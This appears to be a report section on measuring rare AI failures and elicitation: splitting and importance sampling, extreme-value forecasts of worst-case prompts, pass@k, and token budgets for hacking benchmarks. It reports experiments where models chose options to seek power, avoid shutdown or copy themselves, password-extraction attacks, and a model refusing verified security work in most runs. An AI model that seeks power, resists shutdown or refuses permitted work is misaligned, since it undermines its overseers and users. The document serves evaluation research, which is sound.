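Splitting methods break a rare failure into a series of less rare steps, replacing one tiny probability with several moderate conditional ones (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *SCARCE*). If a response has to pass through five stages to reach a failure, and 1 in 10 gets through each stage, the failure rate is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The tester runs 1,000 responses to the first stage, copies those that pass, continues the copies to the second stage, and so on. In the ideal case, 5,000 partial runs estimate the failure rate with a relative error of about 21%. Plain sampling would need 2.2 million responses to reach the same precision.

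The savings are smaller in practice because copies of the same beginning aren't independent, and because the tester needs a score for how close an unfinished response is to failing. Liu and colleagues tested a splitting method called weighted ensemble on a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about once in 80,000 responses. Their best version, which grouped unfinished stories by the model's internal state and later by a toxicity score, was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, and grouping at random was less than a fifth as efficient.

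Even the best version gave poor estimates from single runs. With 14,336 responses, the typical error was about 1.6 times the rate being estimated. On the harmful requests for Llama-3.1-8B, weighted ensemble was off by 14%, 16% and 26%, which was better than the importance sampler but not clearly better than plain sampling.

Wang and colleagues use learned measures of closeness to failure in place of a hand-written score. For attacks on a language model, their estimates had an average relative error of 2.6% when attackers made up at least 1 in 1,000 users. But the reference rates were themselves uncertain by an average of about 28% either way, so the experiment can't show that the estimates are accurate to 2.6%.

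*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* adapts methods from physics that start from existing responses, change part of them, and favour changes that move towards the rare outcome. According to the paper's summary, 8 million generations were enough to study outputs with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion. Plain sampling could not check an estimate that small. Yang and colleagues tested the method on events whose rates they could calculate independently. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found none rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

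### The break-even point

Suppose a better method costs *E* to build and has a speed-up factor of *s*, and each response costs *c*. If plain sampling needs *N* responses, it costs *Nc*, while the better method costs *E* + *Nc*/*s*. The better method is cheaper when

*N* > *E*/(*c* × (1 − 1/*s*)).

If we assume that the better search costs $20,000 to build and needs one-twentieth as many responses, and that each response costs one cent, it breaks even when plain sampling would need 20,000/(0.01 × 0.95), or about 2.1 million, responses. At that point, both approaches cost about $21,050.

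The table applies the same building cost and speed-up to response prices used earlier. The last column gives the failure rate at which the 100/*p* rule requires the break-even number of responses. Building the better search pays only for failures rarer than that.

| Kind of response | Cost of one | Break-even number of plain responses | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | $0.01 | 2,105,000 | 1 in 21,000 |
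| Short exchange | $0.056 | 376,000 | 1 in 3,800 |
| Average agent run | $1.84 | 11,400 | 1 in 114 |
| Long office task | $17.79 | 1,180 | 1 in 12 |

If the tester accepts a relative error of 32% instead of 10%, building the better search in the one-cent example saves more than it costs only if the failure is rarer than about 1 in 210,000.

Increasing the speed-up beyond a factor of about five lowers the break-even point only slightly. In the one-cent example, the break-even point is 2.5 million plain responses for a factor of 5, 2.1 million for 20 and 2.0 million for 156. The cost of building the method matters much more, because halving it halves the break-even point. With a small speed-up, the break-even point is much higher. It is 12 million plain responses for a factor of 1.2, and at a factor of 1 or less the method never pays.

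The formula assumes that a response costs the same under both methods. Importance sampling with a modified model requires the probability of every response under both the original and the modified model, which takes extra computation. If that doubled the cost of a response, a speed-up of 20 would save only as much money as a speed-up of 10 with no added cost.

Yang and colleagues measured a break-even point. Their method, iterative unalignment, trains a copy of the tested model to produce the target event more often while limiting how far the copy departs from the original. It needs a signal that shows which direction to train in, but no examples of the event. The table shows results for events in which GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, writes three particular words in a given order. Both methods' estimates had to be within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95% of repeated tests.

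| Rate of the event | Plain responses | Responses after training | Speed-up without training cost | Speed-up with training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 12 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 113 | 0.42 |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 388 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 1,020 | 7.6 |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090 | 35 |

For the event with a rate of 1 in 9,700, the method needed 113 times fewer responses than plain sampling but more than twice as much computation overall. Dividing the number of plain responses by the last column gives about 69,000 in nearly every row, so training took about as much computation as generating 69,000 plain responses. Plain sampling took less computation when it needed fewer responses than that.

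These figures leave out the researchers' time, and the events were unusually easy to train a model to produce. The tester can read the probability of a particular word at every step, but has no such direct measure for an event like an agent deleting important data. When the three words could appear in any order, the largest speed-up fell from 2,090-fold to 196-fold, or from 35-fold to 11-fold with training included.

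### Spreading the cost over prompts and models

Building a better method is much more likely to pay if it works for many prompts. Angell and colleagues used the same sampler settings for all the requests they tested on each model. Measuring 313 requests with 10,000 plain responses each takes 3.13 million responses, or $31,300 at one cent each. If the better method cost $20,000 to build and needed one-twentieth as many responses, the total would be about $21,600. For 100 requests, plain sampling would cost only $10,000, so building wouldn't pay.

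Each new model needs its own less safe variant and settings, but the software can be reused. If $16,000 of the $20,000 went to software and $4,000 to preparing the first model, the break-even point for the second model would be about 421,000 responses instead of 2.1 million. A developer that tests every new version can recover the cost quickly, but an outside group that tests one model once may never recover it.

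Stored responses are harder to reuse if the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score that counted as a failure, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Estimates from the old importance samples were about 60% off, because the samplers had concentrated on the most toxic stories. Weighted ensemble draws every continuation from the tested model, and most of its versions stayed within about 2% of the true rate. A tester who expects the definition to change may therefore prefer weighted ensemble, despite its smaller speed-up.

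### Access to the model

Angell and colleagues need the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the less safe variant, and iterative unalignment needs them too. Developers have the weights of their own models, but outside testers usually have them only for open models. Weighted ensemble can run without access to the model's internals, though its best results came from using internal states.

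The method in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* needs only control over the prompts. Its weights come from the probabilities with which the tester chose each name and number, so it works on models available only through a company's service. But the tester has to describe the prompts as a template with known probabilities, which is easy for arithmetic problems and hard for real users' requests.

Savings would be worth most for agents, but there is little evidence that the methods work for them. Yang and colleagues tested responses of at most 50 tokens, and Angell and colleagues tested single exchanges with models that don't write out their reasoning first. An agent run may contain 20,000 tokens, over which a difference of 0.1% per token would compound to a weight of about 480 million.

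### Checks before relying on the estimate

The most useful check is to run the new method on failures that are common enough to measure by plain sampling too. A tester could pick 20 prompts with failure rates of around 1 in 1,000 and collect 10,000 plain responses to each. At one cent per response this costs $2,000, which is part of the cost of building the method. The check would catch a sampler that doesn't make failures more common, like the one in Liu and colleagues' test, but it can't prove that the method still works when the failure rate is 1 in a million.

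The tester should also look at the weights. If one response supplies a third of the total weight, the estimate will change greatly depending on whether such a response turns up in the next test. A common summary is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 500 failures with equal weights it is 500, and it approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. But Yang and colleagues stress that good observed weights can't show that the sampler covers every way of failing. In the leaked data example, the effective sample size would be about 500 in the nine tests out of ten that missed every address.

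Repeating the test with the same sampler wouldn't help much there, because most of the repeats would give the same wrong answer. A second sampler, built differently, is more likely to expose the gap. The tester can also read some of the failures and judge whether the tested model would plausibly produce them.

A modest plain sample is a cheap check on any search method's estimate. If the method estimates a failure rate of 1 in a million, the tester can collect 30,000 plain responses for $300 at one cent each. If none fails, the 3/*n* rule puts the rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, without any assumption about the method. If even one fails, the estimate is probably too low, because a true rate of 1 in a million would produce a failure in only about 3% of such samples.

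## Can a small test forecast the worst failures at deployment scale?

A test might contain a few thousand prompts, while the users of a popular model send billions, so the riskiest prompt they send will probably be worse than any in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request for one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion real prompts would contain about 100.

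*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts these failures from the probability that each test prompt gets a harmful response. One prompt might get a harmful response once in 1,000 tries and another once in a billion, but the model may refuse both if it answers each only once. The probabilities show how close the model came to failing, even when the test contains no failures.

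### From ten near misses to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the failure probability *p* of every test prompt.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Rank the prompts by score and keep the ten highest.
4. Give each of the ten a rarity based on its rank. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score counts as a 1 in 1,000 event and the tenth highest as 1 in 100.
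5. Fit a straight line to the ten scores and the logarithms of their rarities, then extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

The score has no upper or lower limit, so the line can continue indefinitely without forecasting a probability above 100%.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest prompt fails once in 10,000 responses and the tenth riskiest once in a million. Their scores are −2.22 and −2.63. If the other eight lie on a straight line between them, the highest score rises by about 0.41 for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

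| Number of prompts | Score of the riskiest | Its failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (the test) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |
| 1 billion | 0.21 | 45% |

One response to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have shown no failures.

The same line gives the share of prompts that fail more often than a given threshold. It reaches a failure probability of 10% at 2.6 million prompts, so about 1 prompt in 2.6 million should fail at least that often. The 3/*n* bound, which needs no extrapolation, would only show that fewer than 3 prompts in 1,000 do.

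A tester can also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every prompt once. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. For example, if each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Because the line depends on only ten prompts, one unusual prompt can change the forecast a lot. If the riskiest test prompt had produced a failure once in 1,000 responses instead of once in 10,000, and the other nine had stayed the same, the forecast for a million prompts would have risen from 1 in 15 (about 7%) to 37%.

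### Why the line might be straight

The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Its central theorem is that if the maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution as the number of values grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. One is for values with very heavy tails and another for values with a ceiling. The third, the Gumbel family, covers many distributions between these extremes, including the normal distribution.

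The Gumbel distribution produces the straight line. Its probability of exceeding a score *x* is

1 − exp(−e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*)),

where *μ* sets the location and *β* the spread. For a high score, the term e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−*ε*) is almost equal to *ε* when *ε* is tiny. The probability is therefore close to e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*), and its logarithm is −(*x* − *μ*)/*β*, which is a straight line in *x*.

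Jones and colleagues suggest that a language model's scores might belong to the Gumbel family, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do. They draw an analogy with training, in which a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers use more computing power. Searching through more prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so its results might improve in a similar way. Because this is only an analogy, the case for the method depends on experiments.

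### How well the forecasts worked

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for instructions involving 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts. They ran the prompts on two Claude models from 2024 and on the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of the prompts and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others.

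Most of these tests used the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, or a key word within it. A single calculation gives this probability exactly, without sampling. But a model can word the same instructions in many other ways, so the probability of one sentence can be far below the probability of a harmful response.

The comparison method, the log-normal baseline, fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The paper gives the average errors in powers of ten, and the table converts them into typical factors.

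| Forecast | Typical error of the straight line | Typical error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the riskiest prompt | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19-fold | 330-fold |

The straight line was clearly better, but a 47-fold error is large. With 1,000 test prompts instead of 100, the straight line's typical error for the riskiest prompt fell from about 105-fold to 22-fold, while the baseline barely improved.

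Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten. The share was 86% when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72% and the 47-fold average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in percentage points.

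In a smaller experiment that was closer to ordinary testing, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 where failures were very rare, and counted how many contained the key word. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the riskiest prompt in use would be no worse than the riskiest in the test was typically off by a factor of about 3. When the highest failure probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three quarters of the time.

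The second set of experiments covered misaligned choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The tested model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* reports an average error of 0.05 in the forecast probability, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

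That advantage was smaller on the questions where a forecast would be most useful, those where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned option the more likely one. On these, the forecast's error was 0.14 and the baseline's was 0.18. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the baseline was slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.06 against 0.07.

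They also used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing attacks, one of which could write more prompts than the other with the same resources. Following the forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. Where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

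The forecasts went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because checking longer ones would have cost too much. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such scales, but in the attack-writing experiment its overestimates grew as the forecasts got longer.

### Why the forecast can be too high or too low

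Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the overestimates to how the method assigns rarity to the top scores. It treats the highest score among 1,000 prompts as a 1 in 1,000 event and the tenth highest as a 1 in 100 event. Their true rarities vary from test to test, but average about 1 in 1,780 and 1 in 105 on a logarithmic scale. Rarity therefore increases about 17-fold between the two scores, but the method assumes a tenfold increase, so its line is usually too steep.

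By their calculations, forecasts in the earlier example would be much too high on average. Suppose the true scores follow the line in the first table exactly, so that the riskiest of a million prompts has a score of −1.00 and fails 6.5% of the time. Forecasts from repeated tests of 1,000 prompts would average a score of about −0.50, which corresponds to a failure rate of 19%.

This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts for the riskiest prompt were too low only 34% of the time. In the conference version of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum describe the bias as favourable to safety. In the newer version, they point out that it isn't a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on the length of the forecast and the shape of the tail. A tester can assign slightly different rarities to the ten scores, which removes the average bias but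 not the random error, and then add a deliberate margin.

The forecast can be much too low when people use a rare, risky kind of prompt that the test lacks. If 1 prompt in 10,000 uses a particularly effective trick, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while a million real prompts will contain about 100. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores come from ordinary prompts and contain little or no information about the trick.

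Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

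The prompts probably explain much of the difference between the two papers. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for a substance from the same instructions, whereas real users write many different kinds of prompt. The outcome being forecast also matters. Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts of response length for WildChat prompts were too high on average, apparently because the longest responses approached a limit.

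### Training a model to be easier to forecast

A better forecasting formula won't help if the ordinary prompts contain no information about the rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small simulated test and a large simulated deployment. They use the test scores to forecast the highest deployment scores, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

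A model could also become predictable by failing more often. In one run without a safeguard against this, the forecast error fell, but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk.

One experiment gave a small model a secret password and told it never to reveal it. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially strong attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold, which is roughly an 8-fold reduction in the error itself. Training the model directly to keep the password instead, or correcting the forecast afterwards, each reduced the squared error less than 6-fold.

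In the other main experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. Forecast training reduced the squared error 14-fold, about as much as ordinary training for better performance did. Adding a correction to the forecast increased the reduction to 52-fold for forecast training and 26-fold for ordinary training.

The password result is less useful for forecasting than it looks, because the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. The model would practically never reveal the password, which leaves a tester little to forecast. Direct safety training lowered the risk about as much.

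A version of the method that keeps the model close to its original behaviour is a better test of whether training can make a remaining risk predictable. It reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password experiment and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts, roughly halving the error itself. The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 new sets of WildChat prompts.

A model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have lowered it by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer responses from a 4-billion-parameter model. The trained model never leaked the password in these responses, while the original model leaked it in 388, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token.

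The remedy needs scores for a large, realistic set of prompts during training. A developer with such a set can use it to make later small tests more accurate, but the results cover only new prompts of the same kinds, so they don't show that training would help with an attack no one had thought of.

### What a tester needs to rely on the forecast

The test prompts must come from the same source as the deployment prompts. Jones and colleagues studied only changes in the number of prompts, and they warn that attackers may change their methods in response to the model. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts in the password experiment only from the mildest kind of attack, and the deployment prompts from the other kinds, the typical error of the untrained model's forecasts rose from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude.

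Other methods of estimating rare failures have similar problems. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often prompts make twelve models use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the source of the prompts. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change a prompt's failure probability by several orders of magnitude. A test that uses one wording of each request may therefore miss the riskiest wording.

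The method also works only if the tail keeps its shape beyond the range tested. Anthropic compares it to predicting a lake's temperature at depth from measurements near the surface, but many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly. A tester with 10,000 prompts can check part of the line by using random groups of 1,000 to forecast results for the other 9,000. If these forecasts are badly wrong, longer-range ones can't be trusted. Even if they are accurate, the line could still bend beyond the range checked.

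The forecast depends on accurate failure probabilities for the riskiest prompts, which can take many responses to measure. With 100 responses per prompt, a prompt that fails once in 10,000 would show no failures 99% of the time, and its score couldn't be calculated. Choosing the highest measured probabilities also favours prompts that happened to fail unusually often. If 1,000 prompts all had a true failure probability of 1%, the highest probability measured from 100 responses each would typically be 5% or 6%, and the line would slope upwards even though every prompt was equally risky.

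One solution is to use the first responses only to find the riskiest prompts, then estimate their probabilities of failure from fresh responses. Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by ending sampling early for prompts unlikely to be among the ten riskiest. The importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues could reduce the cost further where it works. They also applied extreme value theory to its estimates to predict the worst risk on new prompts.

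Without such savings, generating 100 responses to each of 900 prompts would cost about $5,000, at 5.6 cents for each of the 90,000 responses. The same money would buy one response to each of 90,000 different prompts. That larger set would be more likely to include rare kinds of prompt, but a single response to each wouldn't show how risky the worst prompt is.

The tester should also consider which error would do more harm. Schwarzer and Niekum's training penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a way to score estimates of rare failures that can penalise underestimates more heavily. This suits a release decision, where an underestimate could let a dangerous model through.

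A developer can keep updating the forecast after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probability among real prompts and using it to forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. A forecast for ten million prompts, made after the first million, extrapolates only tenfold and uses data from actual users.

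## How much effort shows that a model cannot do a task?

Suppose a tester gives a model ten attempts to break into a simulated company network, and all ten fail. If real users would work in the same way, the exact form of the 3/*n* rule puts the model's success rate below 26% with 95% confidence. But the tester probably wants to know whether a determined attacker could succeed with the model's help. The attacker might try hundreds of times, let each attempt run for days, and write better tools and instructions than the tester did.

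Testing whether a model can do a task at all is different from measuring how often it succeeds. One genuine success can show that the model is capable of the task, even if that result is far from typical. A failure is evidence against the whole set-up, including the prompt, the tools and the token budget as well as the model. Testers call improving that set-up *elicitation*.

### One success in many runs

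*Pass@k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* independent runs at a task. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Success rate of one run | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 20% | 89% | almost 100% |

A tester who makes *n* runs and sees *c* successes might put *c*/*n* into this formula in place of *p*, but the result is too low on average. With a true rate of 2% and ten runs, it would average 12% for pass@10 instead of 18%. The unbiased estimate is

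1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain at least one success. If one run in ten succeeds, for example, 126 of the 252 possible groups of five leave it out, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The tester needs at least *k* runs, and preferably many more, because with exactly *k* the estimate for a task can only be 0 or 100%. The formula also assumes a fixed number of runs, so it doesn't work for a tester who stops at the first success.

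Pass@k scores can't be compared directly with single-run scores. A model with a pass@10 of 18% may be no better than one that scores 2% on single runs. Converting one score into the other for a whole benchmark requires the results for each task. For example, a model with a 2% chance of solving each task and a model that always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the rest both average 2% on single runs, but their pass@100 scores are 87% and 2%.

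Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on Intercode, a set of 79 hacking exercises. On 49% of the exercises, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. The other model did so on 57%. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) gave each model one five-step attempt at a set of hacking subtasks, and warns against comparing such scores with the best-of-*k* figures in developers' reports.

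Pass@k is relevant only if someone can tell which run succeeded, as an attacker can after getting into a network. A patient given ten different diagnoses doesn't know which is right. In a review of ways to measure capability, METR (2026) quotes an earlier finding that AlphaCode, a programming system, solved almost nothing on its first try, but over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. METR also quotes evidence that without an automatic check, common ways of picking the best answer stop improving after several hundred samples.

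The judge's false positives also accumulate over repeated runs, as they do in tests for rare failures, so a single success in 100 runs may be a grading error.

Showing that pass@k is low takes many runs. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 tries has less than a 5% chance of success, a tester needs about 5,840 runs with no successes. At the average leaderboard price of $1.84 per run, that would cost about $10,700 for a single task. The result would apply only to runs of the same length with the same tools.

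### What larger token budgets reveal

Most agent tests stop a run after a set number of tokens, steps or hours. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular published a study of whether these limits hide what models can do, which AISI reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each organisation ran some of its private hacking tasks on models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that helped the models keep track of earlier work that no longer fitted in their working memory.

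On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older ones gained less.

An average run at AISI's limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. At the average price, five runs of each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. The study had enough runs to show that success rises with budget, but AISI acknowledges that it had too few to measure the success rates precisely.

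*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same institute, looked beyond hacking. It covered up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, two of which were hacking tests for which the institute already had results. The main experiment ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on the other five benchmarks. Each model made ten runs at each task. In five runs, the software reported whether each submitted answer was right, and in the other five it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The model could keep submitting new answers, up to 999 times.

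For each benchmark, the table compares the usual published budget with the larger budget in the study. Where published budgets vary, the table shows the largest of them.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
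| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are partly due to their large usual budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on these benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench's usual budget is small, but the models had already stopped improving within it. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the study used only 12 of its problems, so each was worth about 8 percentage points.

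McFadyen and colleagues credited each run with its best answer, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. This score can't decrease as the budget grows, so the curves can't show whether longer runs sometimes lead to worse answers. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks.

Feedback on whether each answer was right mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where allowing further answers raised the score by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. The first figure is a poor guide to the gain a user without an answer key would see.

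### A few long runs or many short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens to spend on a task can buy one long run or ten short ones. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that a run succeeds within *t* tokens. Splitting a budget *B* into *k* equal runs gives a success chance of

1 − (1 − *p*(*B*/*k*))ᵏ.

If a run of 1 million tokens succeeds 3% of the time, ten such runs have a 26% chance of at least one success. A single run of 10 million tokens is better only if its chance of success is above 26%. But if the task needs at least 2 million tokens, all ten short runs will fail.

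McFadyen and colleagues compared the two plans by working out what their runs would have achieved with smaller budgets. The table shows average scores when one run gets the whole budget and when ten runs share it.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | Ten short runs | Ten runs become better at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
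| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

On the two question-answering benchmarks, a short run is long enough to produce an answer, so the tester gains more from starting a new run than from extending the current one. On the other three, an agent has to build up its work over many steps, so splitting the budget into runs that are too short leaves all of them unfinished.

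Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. A tester without earlier results should probably use several long runs for an agent task and many short runs for a question that needs no tools.

### Why newer models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into three parts. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. *Reliability* is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and *efficiency* is how few tokens it needs to solve them. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in the analysis and greater reliability on five, but greater efficiency on only four.

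The token budget matters more for more capable models because they can do harder tasks, which usually take longer. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run at each task with the time a skilled person would need. Agents needed thousands of tokens for work that a person could finish in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A budget of 1 million tokens therefore doesn't affect the results of an older model that can't do hour-long tasks anyway, but it hides much of what a newer model can do. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

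The token budget can also change how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI measured hacking tasks by how long they take a human, and estimated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the upward trend in these estimates was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

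MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the largest useful budget has grown over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Performance still levelled off at some budget in every period it covered. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that rising inference costs can mean that models are doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or that they are spending more on the same tasks.

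### When a bigger budget buys little

A model that fails after running out of tokens would not necessarily have succeeded with more. One of the models Seah and colleagues tested hit the limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed runs on Cybench, a set of difficult hacking challenges, but doubling the limit barely changed the model's success rate. The other model usually ended its failed runs long before reaching the limit.

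Extra budget may also help more with attack than with defence. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested agents on Cybench and on BOTS v1, in which the agent searches a company's security records to work out how an attack happened. When DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit on BOTS was doubled from $2.10 to $4.20 per question, its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −4.9 to +6.9 points, so a modest benefit remains possible. A separate limit of 250 messages cut off 14 of the 93 runs at the higher budget, which may have hidden part of the gain.

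The other models make the contrast less clear. Kassianik and colleagues counted any completed run that cost more than $0.80 as a failure. The table shows how many points each model gained when the limit was raised to $2.10.

| Model | Attack (Cybench) | Defence (BOTS v1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |

GPT-5.5 gained more on defence because it had already solved most of the attack challenges cheaply. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that defensive agents often spend the extra money on more searches after missing the important record. An attacking agent gets clearer feedback because a faulty exploit fails at once, and the agent can then use the remaining budget to try another.

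### Returns to better tools and prompts

Engineering effort is a second way to get better results from a model. A tester can rewrite the instructions, add tools such as a command line, or build a *scaffold*, software that runs the model in a loop and passes it the results of its actions. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training the model with 5 to 20 times more computing power would have.

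That range is the difference between little elicitation and a lot of it. Refining a scaffold that already works may make almost no difference. METR (2026) compared its own simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for programming with their own models. METR estimated how long a task each combination of model and scaffold could complete half the time, then repeated the calculation on resampled data. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat it in 14.5% for GPT-5. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

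Seah and colleagues also found no significant effect from changing the prompt or removing a single tool. The result about tools is weaker than it sounds, because an agent without the Python tool could still run Python from the command line.

Fixing a fault can change a score greatly. In Kassianik and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol at first solved only 9.4% of Cybench because it refused in 106 of 117 runs. After OpenAI verified the account for security work, the model solved 87.2%. Other things may also have changed between the two tests, since the same model's defence score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. But the first result measured the model's refusals rather than its hacking ability.

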